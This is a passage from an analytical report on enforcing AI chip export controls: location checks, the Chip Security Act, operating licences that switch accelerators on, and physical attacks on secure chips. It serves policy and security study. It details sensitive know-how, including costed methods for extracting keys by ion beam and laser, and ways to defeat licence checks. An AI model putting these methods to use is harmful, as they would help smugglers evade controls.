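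Even correct location reports do not detect some forms of evasion. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, when a GPU in a crate cannot respond to landmarks. The regulator would learn of the diversion only when the chip failed to come online at its destination. A Chinese company can also rent accelerators that stay in Malaysia and use them over the internet. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department addressed such remote access in separate rules, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

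### Fleet Intelligence as an export-control tool

NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service for keeping data centres running well. The customer installs the software, which can read a GPU's data but can't change how the GPU works. NVIDIA also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said that same month that the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. The service became generally available in May 2026 for free.

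Fleet Intelligence has since become less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud providers outside the US to use the service. CBS News's *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reported that the providers would use it to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. NVIDIA also said that it would visit customers' sites after delivery and that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

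That is a small number for this industry. NVIDIA says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, and Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000. The figure also includes only enrolled chips, and smugglers have good reason not to enrol theirs. NVIDIA hasn't published a starting date for the new requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA also hasn't disclosed penalties for providers that don't comply.

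NVIDIA's own descriptions of the service mention location only in connection with "compute zones", groups of machines that the customer has enrolled at the same site. An audit that relied on those groups would depend on what the customer reported, so it would be much easier to deceive than one that used delays and signatures. That advantage of delays and signatures would be limited to Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips unless NVIDIA extends attestation to Hopper.

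### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the bill applies to high-performance AI chips in the export-control classes 3A090 and 4A090.

A marked-up draft from July 2025, published by the House Rules Committee, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for every covered chip before export, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the law takes effect. Exporters would have to promptly report credible information that a chip is somewhere other than its authorised location. The original wording required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms. The draft changes this to "secured by", which seems to leave room for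 methods outside the chip. The draft also extends the deadline for imposing the reporting duty from 180 days after enactment to one year.

A company could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, according to Infobae, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest option. MIT Technology Review also considered them the hardest to evade. It makes sense that signals are harder to evade than sworn statements, which a smuggler can falsify, but it is less obvious that they are harder to evade than inspections, since an inspector can notice a decoy that a signal check would accept. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends inspections for high-risk exports because they are effective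 but too labour-intensive for routine use. Signals could be used for routine checks and to decide where to send inspectors.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), of which NVIDIA is a member, came out against the bill on 3 March 2026. It said it could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned of damage to trust in American chips. In a joint letter that Punchbowl News published, SIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have NIST and the industry evaluate the technology before imposing any requirement.

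The demonstration on H100s and NVIDIA's own software make it hard to argue that location checks may be infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could comply, though they never put this in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. It is fairer to call the checks untested, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how many chips with honest owners would fail on ordinary networks, or how much effort cheating would take. The sponsors concede in a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton that "no tool is foolproof", and they defend the checks as a deterrent.

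Foreign customers' trust is a separate problem. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, and buyers elsewhere might turn to suppliers such as Huawei if they see American chips as surveillance devices. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and does not ban them.

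*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 and that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott became the last of the leading lawmakers to agree to include it in the final defence package, according to anonymous sources in Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. They said the bill had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

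If the Act becomes law, it will help the government find diverted chips but will not stop them from working. Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

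## Operating licences that switch a chip on

An operating licence is a signed, limited permission for a chip to run. Unlike a location report, it can stop a diverted accelerator from working. If the chip needs a new licence every week, the regulator can stop issuing them. CNAS compares these licences to the keys that unlock paid software, except that the owner has to keep renewing them.

James Petrie, one of the researchers behind flexHEG, has worked out two versions in detail. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes the firmware check, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes the security blocks.

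### From nonce to expiry

In the embedded off-switch, each security block keeps a usage allowance and goes through this loop:

1. When the power comes on, the allowance is zero and the block stops the part of the chip that it controls. It draws a random nonce and sends it out.
2. The owner passes the nonce to the issuer, over the internet or on a storage device.
3. If the issuer approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
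4. The owner loads the licence into the chip. The block checks the signature with the issuer's public key and confirms that the licence matches its nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. It subtracts one for each operation. At zero it stops again and needs another licence.

The owner relays all the messages but gains nothing by altering or reusing them. An altered licence fails the signature check, and an old one contains the wrong nonce. An honest owner avoids interruptions by requesting the next licence before the current one expires.

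Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles instead of operations, and its example licence allows 10^15 of them. On a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, this lasts

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or 6.8 days. An owner who halves the clock speed can stretch the licence to two weeks, but the chip does no more work in that time.

The owner could block a remote "off" signal by unplugging the network cable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* adds that the chips may be in unknown locations and shielded from radio signals. With a licence, unplugging the cable only stops the next permission from arriving, so the chip stops working when its current licence runs out. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the control that brakes a train if the driver lets go of it.

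The issuer can't stop a chip at once, however, because the chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. A short licence limits this delay but also makes honest owners more vulnerable to a broken connection or a failure at the issuer. Theft is a partial exception to the delay, because the off-switch loses its allowance when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs an accelerator needs a new licence to restart it.

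### Checking licences in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* aims for a design that manufacturers could deliver to existing chips as an update. Each licence names a chip, states an allowance and carries a licence number. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. The licences therefore don't need a nonce, and the issuer can send them in advance, even by email for a data centre with no internet connection.

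This design depends on three features of the chip. Secure boot stops the chip from running altered firmware. Rollback protection, a counter of firmware versions that can only go up, blocks the manufacturer's own older firmware, which has no licence check. Protected memory records which licences the chip has used. If the chip kept this record in ordinary flash, an owner could restore an old copy and use a licence again.

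Petrie infers from NVIDIA's documentation that the H100 has the necessary features, but he could not establish how much protected memory it has left. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits would last about five years with 18-day licences, but less than two years with one-week licences. A chip without enough protected memory could instead request permission with a nonce each time it starts.

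If the issuer sends licences in advance, an owner who expects a ban could stockpile them by running the chips half the time, then keep computing after the issuer stops signing. Petrie suggests that the issuer require attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before sending more. Licences tied to a nonce avoid much of the problem, since the owner can't request one for a nonce that the chip hasn't generated yet.

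In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and that a more robust version would take six months. Deployment could follow within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware. He called the development estimate rough because manufacturers don't publish enough about their chips. The update would have to reach accelerators that customers already own, and each customer would have to raise the rollback counter after installing it. Petrie suggests making this a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade a smuggler, who can keep using the old firmware.

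A thief who stole the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could defeat the system without the issuer's key. The firmware contains the issuer's public key, so the thief could sign a version that contains a different public key or omits the licence check. A careless manufacturer could cause similar damage by releasing a flawed version, because rollback protection blocks only versions older than the one recorded in the chip's counter. A chip that last updated before the flawed release could install it at any time.

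### Precedents in commercial chips

Intel already sells some server processors with specialised circuits switched off, such as those that speed up encryption or data compression. Under its On Demand programme, introduced with the Xeon processors of 2023, the customer buys a licence and loads it into the processor, which then activates the circuits. The rest of the processor works without a licence, and a one-time activation doesn't expire. On Demand shows that a manufacturer can distribute licences for individual chips. But its licences control only extra features, whereas an AI operating licence would control the whole accelerator, so an owner would gain more by defeating it.

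NVIDIA's 2021 attempt to restrict cryptocurrency mining is closer to the governance case, because some owners badly wanted to remove the restriction. NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. It said a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks, NVIDIA itself published a test driver containing internal development code that removed the limit on some computers. It withdrew the driver, but miners had already downloaded it.

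The miners did not need to forge a signature, because the driver came from NVIDIA. Rollback protection would not have stopped them either, since the faulty driver was the newest version. If a manufacturer released accelerator firmware that skipped the licence check, owners who installed it would have no reason to accept a later correction. The issuer could then no longer pressure them by withholding licences.

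*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* expects a licence check to be simpler than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to recognise particular workloads. That removes one source of mistakes but doesn't protect against releasing the wrong file.

### Thousands of checks across the die

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes giving each accelerator thousands of security blocks, each with its own licence check, to remove the single point of failure. A compact circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator and the counter bring the total to about 40,000 transistors per block. Even 10,000 blocks would use only about half a per cent of an H100's transistors.

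Each block also performs a small task the accelerator needs. For example, it might send a data packet left if the first bit of the packet's address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the allowance runs out, packets stop moving through that block. An attacker who destroys the block also destroys the circuit that routes the packets, so unlocking the accelerator means disabling most of the checks while keeping the circuits beside them intact. An attacker might also write programs that use only the parts of the chip that have no blocks. To prevent this, auditors would have to confirm from the layout that every route for data or computation passes through several blocks.

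The paper's main goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, which could spend $100,000 per chip, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The off-switch can meet this goal even if a laboratory unlocks a few chips, as long as each further chip needs the same slow physical work. A state attacker, which the paper treats as a more ambitious threat, might spend more or interfere with the design before manufacture.

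Ten thousand copies of one circuit also have the same flaws, so a malformed licence that can make one block wrongly add to its allowance can do the same to all of them. Petrie therefore recommends putting several different designs on each chip, with different signature algorithms, so that a flaw in one design leaves the others working.

Every block needs its own licence, which creates a lot of traffic. With 128-bit nonces, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes for each renewal, though the paper estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip. For 100,000 such chips with daily licences, the issuer would have to sign a billion licences a day, or about 11,600 per second. The paper acknowledges that owners may worry about leaks, especially in data centres they keep off the internet. Their concern is reasonable, because nobody can distinguish a random nonce from encrypted data. An owner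 would have to inspect the circuit to know that it sends only nonces.

The random numbers must not repeat, or an old licence would work again. A million accelerators with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10^13 licences. The chance that a new 128-bit random number matches any earlier one is around 10^-25, so an attacker would do better to interfere with the random number generator. The paper proposes combining several random sources, so that biasing one is not enough.

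Some blocks could avoid random numbers by combining a block number with a licence counter stored in antifuses. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. But writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block. If an attacker cuts off that voltage, the counter doesn't change and the same licence works again. The block should confirm that the counter has changed before it adds to the allowance.

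### What the chip has to keep secret

The main version of the off-switch stores only the issuer's public key. An attacker who read that key with a perfect microscope still couldn't sign a licence, because signing requires the private key, which the issuer keeps elsewhere.

The paper also describes blocks that use symmetric keys, as a safeguard against quantum computers. These blocks hold 256-bit keys in antifuses, and the issuer keeps copies. Anyone who extracts a key can make licences for that block indefinitely. Giving each block a different key forces an attacker to repeat the extraction thousands of times per chip.

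| Type of licence check | What the block stores | What the issuer stores | What an attacker gains by reading the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key signature | The issuer's public key | One private key | Nothing that helps to make a licence |
| Symmetric key | A secret key | A copy of each block's key | Unlimited licences for that block |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits | A copy of each block's bits | Unlimited licences for that block |

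All three types are vulnerable to bypass. Without knowing any secret, an attacker may be able to disturb a block as it checks a licence, or cut and reconnect its wires so that the check has no effect.

A block without a secret also can't prove which chip its nonce came from. A company with 1,000 registered accelerators and 100 smuggled ones could switch off 100 registered chips and send the issuer nonces from the smuggled chips instead. The issuer would still control how many accelerators the company can run, but not which ones or where. A company with broken or idle chips could also sell the licences meant for them.

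To prevent this, each accelerator would need a secure element that signs the nonces with a key unique to the chip. Someone who extracted the key from a registered accelerator could then use it to obtain licences for a smuggled one, but only as long as the issuer kept approving the registered chip. The company still couldn't make licences itself.

### A licence without cryptography

For the third type of block, someone at a trusted facility writes 10,000 random bits into the block's antifuses and gives the issuer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the bits at those positions. This design does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

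Each licence reveals part of the secret to the owner. To limit this, these blocks would use monthly licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* allows for about 100 licences in five years, provided that the chip doesn't restart often. These reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits that a new nonce selects and would have to guess the other 25, which takes about 2^25 (34 million) guesses. The paper concludes that a block that allows one guess per second can resist for about a year.

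The attacker can do much better by drawing a fresh nonce for each guess, because some nonces happen to request mostly known bits. The attacker knows a requested bit half the time and guesses it correctly half of the remaining time, so the chance of getting one bit right is 0.75. The chance of getting all 50 right is

0.75^50 ≈ 5.7 × 10^-7,

or one in 1.8 million. At one try per second, success takes about 20 days on average. A successful guess yields a licence for a month, so the attacker could keep the block running most of the time.

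The assumption that the attacker knows half the secret is pessimistic, though. Nonces choose positions at random, so later licences often repeat bits that earlier ones have revealed. The expected number of revealed bits after 100 licences is

10,000 × (1 − 0.995^100) ≈ 3,940.

The chance of getting one bit right falls to about 0.697, and the chance of getting all 50 right to one in 68 million. The average time rises to about two years. An owner can shorten it by sending the issuer only nonces that request new bits, which brings the total back towards 5,000 and the time back towards 20 days.

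All these figures except the paper's own assume that the block discards a nonce after one wrong guess. If it allows unlimited guesses, the attacker can wait for an unusually easy nonce and then try every combination of the unknown bits. With 3,940 known bits, about one nonce in 24,000 involves at most 16 unknown bits, or 65,536 combinations. If each nonce and each guess takes one second, the attack takes about a day.

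The weakness is easy to repair. If the block stored 20,000 bits and requested 100 at a time, an attacker who knew half of the stored bits would succeed about once in 3 × 10^12 tries (0.75^-100). With one guess per nonce and one try per second, that would take about 100,000 years. This would require twice as many antifuses, and the designer would still have to stop the attacker from reading them directly.

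### Foster's licensing bill

No US law requires operating licences, and the Chip Security Act would not change that. According to CSIS, an earlier draft of the Act postponed stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

The stricter bill that Representative Bill Foster plans for 2027 would require an advanced GPU to verify its licence before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In 2025 he had already announced a bill that would have combined location checks with a measure to stop unlicensed chips from booting, according to Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. Reuters reported that the 2025 bill would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. Petrie's more optimistic estimate for a robust firmware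 version is also six months, for development alone. A hardware version would take years.

If a chip checks its licence only when it connects to the internet, a smuggler can avoid the check by keeping a training cluster offline, because the accelerators need fast connections to one another but not to anything outside. A check before the chip starts computing would cover this case. It would also have to repeat while the chip is running, because a chip can run for months without restarting.

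### A kill switch in the issuer's hands

An issuer can refuse to renew a licence, which gives it power over hardware that someone else has paid for. This is the main political objection to operating licences, and it is especially serious for buyers abroad. If the issuer were an American agency, it could stop a foreign company's accelerators during a trade dispute without proving that the company had broken any rule.

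China raised the issue on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator made for the Chinese market. According to TRT World, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature technologies for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and demanded an explanation and supporting documents. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* notes that the US had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

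NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a blog post a few days later. In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also rejected proposals to add such controls, writing that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and other systems that use the GPUs.

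A kill switch, as NVIDIA uses the term, disables a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. An operating licence differs because the buyer would know about it before the sale and the issuer would need no connection to the chip. CNAS makes a similar distinction when it argues that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. These differences answer only part of the objection, because knowing about the licence in advance would not help a hospital whose accelerators stop when an issuer withholds it. Limiting the rule to data-centre accelerators would exempt most scanners and cars, but a hospital that analyses its scans in the cloud would still be affected.

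CNAS also suggests requiring the security features first and leaving them unused until they are needed. That would save time in an emergency, but a foreign buyer might think it confirms the Chinese regulator's suspicion, because the chip would arrive with an inactive switch that another government could later use.

An attacker who steals the issuer's private key can license any chip, and one who destroys every copy can permanently disable them all. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions, protected by hardware security modules. Each backup makes accidental loss less likely but gives thieves another target. If the designer has wired the public key into the silicon, the issuer can't replace a stolen key on existing chips. The paper suggests limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches, though the foundry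 would then need at least one new mask for each batch.

### Sharing and limiting the issuer's power

One reply to the objection is to divide control of the key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds. In general, n parties hold keys and a licence needs signatures from any k of them. A thief must then steal k keys to make a licence, and n − k + 1 parties must refuse to sign to block one.

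| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five keys makes a thief's task hardest, but it lets any one government shut the chips down. If one key is enough, a single friendly government can keep them running, but a thief's task is easiest. Requiring three of the five is a compromise, though its value depends on who holds the keys. A Chinese buyer would gain little if the United States and two close allies held three of them, because those three could stop any chip by refusing together.

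Sharing control doesn't have to make the circuits larger. In a threshold signature scheme, each party holds a share of one private key, and any k of them can together produce one ordinary signature without assembling the key in one place. The security block checks the signature with a single public key and can't detect how many parties took part. Buyers would have to verify that the parties really had divided the key, because a government that had secretly kept the whole key could sign alone.

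Petrie would also keep manufacturers from deciding who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in avoiding the bad publicity of a refusal. Manufacturers could still distribute licences through their existing servers.

Buyers could also demand to inspect the design. If the manufacturer publishes the circuit and lets outside experts take apart a random sample of chips, those experts can check whether the blocks do anything beyond verifying licences and counting down. This addresses the fear of hidden access and secret data collection, but buyers still can't know whether the issuer will renew the licence next month.

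Longer licences give buyers more direct protection. An owner with a one-year licence has time to negotiate, go to court or buy other chips after the issuer stops cooperating. The drawback for the issuer is that a smuggled accelerator may also work for up to a year. With Petrie's firmware design, the issuer could deliberately give a trusted buyer a year's supply of weekly licences. Petrie treats stockpiling licences as a form of evasion, but here it would protect the buyer.

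The basic version of the embedded off-switch can't offer this guarantee. Its allowance returns to zero whenever the power fails, so even the holder of a one-year licence would need the issuer's cooperation after a blackout. Saving the allowance in protected memory would solve the problem, but every block would then need memory that the owner can't reset to an earlier value. Saving it would also remove the protection against thieves who unplug the chip.

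Buyers may accept some dependence if the alternative is no chip. Petrie argues that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and CNAS proposes adjusting export permissions according to each device's security features. The prospect of more sales would give NVIDIA a commercial reason to build the controls it now opposes. This arrangement would work best for buyers who have no good alternative supplier, and less well in China, where the government is already suspicious and Huawei sells its own accelerators.

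## Physical probing and protective enclosures

A chip's signed reports are trustworthy only as long as nobody copies its key. The owner of an accelerator can take it to a laboratory, open it and study it for months. The equipment is sold commercially because chipmakers use it to find out why chips fail. Designers can make the silicon harder to read and can also surround it with an enclosure that detects tampering.

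### How attackers get inside a chip

Attackers usually begin by removing part of the package, the protective material around the die. They can then record signals while the chip runs, alter its circuits, or scan its memory with the power off.

| Method | What the attacker does | Main equipment | State of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact probing | Touches a wire with a fine needle and records its signals | Probing station | Running |
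| Circuit editing | Cuts wires or adds new ones | Focused ion beam | Off during the edit, running afterwards |
| Optical probing | Shines infrared light through the back of the die and measures the reflection | Laser scanning microscope | Running |
| Imaging stored bits | Scans memory cells to see which ones hold a 1 | Electron microscope or focused ion beam | Off, and usually destroyed |

A focused ion beam is a narrow beam of charged atoms, often gallium, that can produce images, remove material and lay down new metal. Attackers often use it to prepare a chip for another method, for example by uncovering a buried wire so that a needle can reach it. O'Gara and colleagues note that ion-beam machines and scanning electron microscopes are getting cheaper. Attackers can also use chipmakers' methods for examining faulty chips, which keep improving.

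Invasive attacks leave traces on the chip or even destroy it, according to *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011), a university lecture. The damage helps an inspector only if the owner has to produce the chip. An owner who destroyed an accelerator to read its key could claim that it had burned out, so a regulator would have to collect broken accelerators as well as inspect working ones.

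### Tapping a working security chip

In 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, showed that he could read secrets from an Infineon security chip that computer manufacturers used as a trusted platform module. Redmondmag's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010) reports that the chip belonged to the SLE 66PE family and that the attack required an ion-beam workstation.

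Tarnovsky got past a mesh of fine wires covering a security chip's core and placed a needle on the connection between the processor and its memory, according to Robertson's *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (2010). The instructions on that connection were unencrypted, so he could follow the program and learn the secrets it handled. He also had to avoid software traps that reacted to mistakes. The attack took him six months to develop.

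Tarnovsky said the method would work on other Infineon chips with the same basic design, including some in game consoles and satellite television equipment. If so, a second chip would have taken him much less than six months, because he already knew the layout and the traps. He could not say whether it would work on other manufacturers' chips.

Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that the skill required made it unlikely to affect many users. A company vice president called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That is reasonable when a thief would have to steal computers one by one, but less reassuring when the attacker owns thousands of chips of the same design.

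A mesh on the front of the die also leaves the back exposed. iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips* reports that researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and the security company IOActive thinned the silicon from behind, used an infrared camera to find where the encryption was running, and then used an ion beam. They demonstrated this on a low-security Atmel chip from video recorders. They argued, but did not demonstrate, that it would also work on highly secure chips.

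### Copying an SRAM PUF

An SRAM PUF leaves no key in an unpowered chip, but *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) found that standard failure-analysis equipment can recover the PUF's complete power-up pattern. It concluded that SRAM PUFs are only marginally better than ordinary memory for storing keys.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) went further and made a physical copy, using a focused ion beam to alter another chip's memory until it produced the same response as the original. Slides by the same group, *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), show that the altered memory remained fully functional. The target was a proof-of-concept PUF, not a commercial product with additional defences.

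Copying a whole PUF this way takes many edits. The design in *PUF for the Commons* uses 2,904 memory cells for a 128-bit key. About half of the cells in a second chip would already favour the right value by chance, so an attacker would have to alter roughly 1,450, or somewhat fewer because the error-correcting code tolerates mistakes. An attacker who wants to forge reports doesn't need to make these edits, because they can compute the key on a laptop once they have read the pattern and the public helper data.

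A physical copy would be useful against a verifier who insists on testing the hardware itself, because the verifier could no longer assume that a matching pattern came from the original chip.

### Reading keys with light

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the die, where fewer wires block it. The reflected light varies slightly with the voltage on a transistor. An attacker can make the chip repeat an operation many times, average out the noise, and recover the signal without touching a wire.

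In 2017, Tajik and colleagues used this method, with expensive equipment, on a Xilinx Kintex-7, a 28 nm field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure by loading a design file, which is often encrypted to keep competitors from copying it. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) reports that the researchers located the connection that carried the decrypted design and read the data there. They didn't need the key because the chip had already decrypted the design.

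The following year, Lohrke and colleagues attacked the battery-backed key memory of a 20 nm Xilinx UltraScale FPGA. They warmed small areas of the memory with a laser, which changed the current the memory drew by an amount that depended on whether a cell held a 0 or a 1. They worked out the encryption key from these changes.

Optical attacks can do less damage than other invasive methods. Rahman and colleagues class optical probing of flip-chip packages as potentially non-invasive, because the die sits face down on its connections and an attacker can reach its back without polishing the silicon. Data-centre accelerators also use flip-chip packages, so an owner might remove the cooler, read the key and put the cooler back, leaving an inspector little to find beyond signs that someone had handled the accelerator.

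### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

Until recently, many specialists considered antifuses a particularly safe place to store a key. Programming an antifuse makes a tiny break in an insulating layer, which may be only a nanometre thick, too thin for a scanning electron microscope to show the break. A transmission electron microscope can show it, but a laboratory would have to cut out and prepare each sample separately, at about $3,000 apiece, so reading a 256-bit key could cost more than half a million dollars.

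A much cheaper method came out of a competition in which Raspberry Pi, a British computer company, offered a prize for reading a secret from the antifuses of its RP2350, a 40 nm microcontroller. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the winning entries, from IOActive, which used a focused ion beam to see the electrical effect of the break instead of the break itself. The beam deposits charge on the metal contacts above the cells. If an antifuse has been programmed, the charge drains away and its contact looks bright in the image; otherwise the contact keeps its charge and looks dark.

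The researchers needed two test chips and about three days to learn the memory's layout. After that, they needed only one target chip, about a day to prepare it and a few hours on an ion-beam machine. Such a machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but they found university laboratories that rent one out for about $200 an hour, or twice that with a trained operator. Even 24 hours with an operator would cost less than $10,000.

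The attack has a limitation. Each contact serves two cells, and the image shows only whether at least one of them holds a 1. If a manufacturer stores a key in one half of these pairs and leaves the other half blank, the attacker gets the complete key. Zonenberg and colleagues expect this to be common on the RP2350. If the other half holds a second random key, however, a bright contact could mean 01, 10 or 11. Three quarters of the contacts will be bright, and the attacker then knows only that a given bit of the first key is 1 with probability two thirds. The remaining uncertainty about a 256-bit key is

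256 × 0.75 × H(2/3) ≈ 176 bits,

where H(2/3) ≈ 0.918 is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes two thirds of the time. That is far too much to search.

Manufacturers can use this limitation as a defence on chips they have already designed. If they write every 0 as the pair 01 and every 1 as 10, all contacts look bright and the image reveals nothing. Zonenberg and colleagues think attackers could probably defeat this by reading the two cells separately, and they were considering several ways to do so. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* therefore recommends storing a much larger block of such pairs and hashing it to make the key.

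Hashing makes reading errors harder for an attacker to correct. If an improved attack misread 1 per cent of the pairs, a 256-bit key would contain two or three wrong bits, which an attacker could find with a few million guesses. A block of 4,096 pairs would contain about 41 wrong bits, with roughly 2^327 possible combinations of positions. Even one wrong bit changes the hash completely, so the attacker couldn't tell whether a guess was close.

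### How far these attacks carry over to accelerators

None of these attacks targeted an AI accelerator, and an accelerator's small features would make some of them much harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that features on processes below 7 nm are smaller than the most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve. O'Gara and colleagues add that newer chips have more layers of metal, which makes it harder to find and reach a particular circuit. Both obstacles protect transistors and the fine wires next to them better than the wider wires in the upper layers, so a designer should keep keys and the results of licence checks out of those upper layers.

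Small features give less protection against light. The infrared light in these attacks has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, so the laser spot covered many transistors at once even on the 28 nm chip, and the attack still worked. On a 5 nm chip the spot covers many more, and their signals blend together. But a device secret is the same at every start, so an attacker can restart the chip as often as necessary to get a clear measurement. Cooling the chip during the attack may not be a serious obstacle either, because the secure element can start while the computing cores remain idle. Some of the latest manufacturing processes, such as Intel's 18A, could help the defender by putting power wiring on the back of the die, where it would block much of the light.

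Stored bits may be the easiest part of an accelerator to read, because memory arrays have a regular, easily recognised structure and fuse cells have not shrunk as much as logic. The break in a metal fuse is often large enough to see with an ordinary electron microscope. The ion-beam attack on antifuses only has to distinguish the contacts, which are much bigger than the broken insulation. Zonenberg and colleagues argue that the same physics applies to antifuses from many foundries and processes. Raspberry Pi shares that expectation but points out that IOActive had not yet tested the method on other antifuse designs or processes. It also described the result as "almost" a demonstration, because the attack could not separate the paired cells.

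If the secure element is a separate chip on an older process, it lacks the protection that small features provide. An attacker would not need to edit a 5 nm accelerator to steal a key from a 40 nm chip beside it. A separate chip can partly compensate, because its designer has more freedom to add shields and sensors than on a die that must also fit computing cores.

Zonenberg and colleagues recommend assuming that a determined attacker can read any memory on a chip. They suggest encrypting stored secrets with circuits that are hard to find because they are scattered among millions of ordinary gates. They think it is even better to give every chip a different key, or to use public-key cryptography that requires no valuable secret on the chip. The main version of the embedded off-switch already uses public-key cryptography this way, but a chip that signs reports can't, because it needs its own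 private key.

### Shields and sensors

A shield mesh is a pattern of thin wires over the protected part of a chip or circuit board. A monitoring circuit measures the wires continuously. The simplest version measures their resistance, which rises sharply when someone cuts a wire. An attacker can try to keep current flowing by connecting a bypass before cutting.

A more sensitive version measures capacitance, the amount of charge that two nearby conductors hold at a given voltage. For two flat plates, capacitance is proportional to their area, so a hole reduces it. A hole 1 mm across removes about 0.8 mm². If a single pair of plates covers 1,000 mm², the capacitance falls by only 0.08 per cent, and a change in temperature could have a similar effect. If the designer divides the same wall into 100 sections of 10 mm², the hole reduces the capacitance of one section by about 8 per cent. More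 sections make small holes easier to detect but need more wiring and more measurements.

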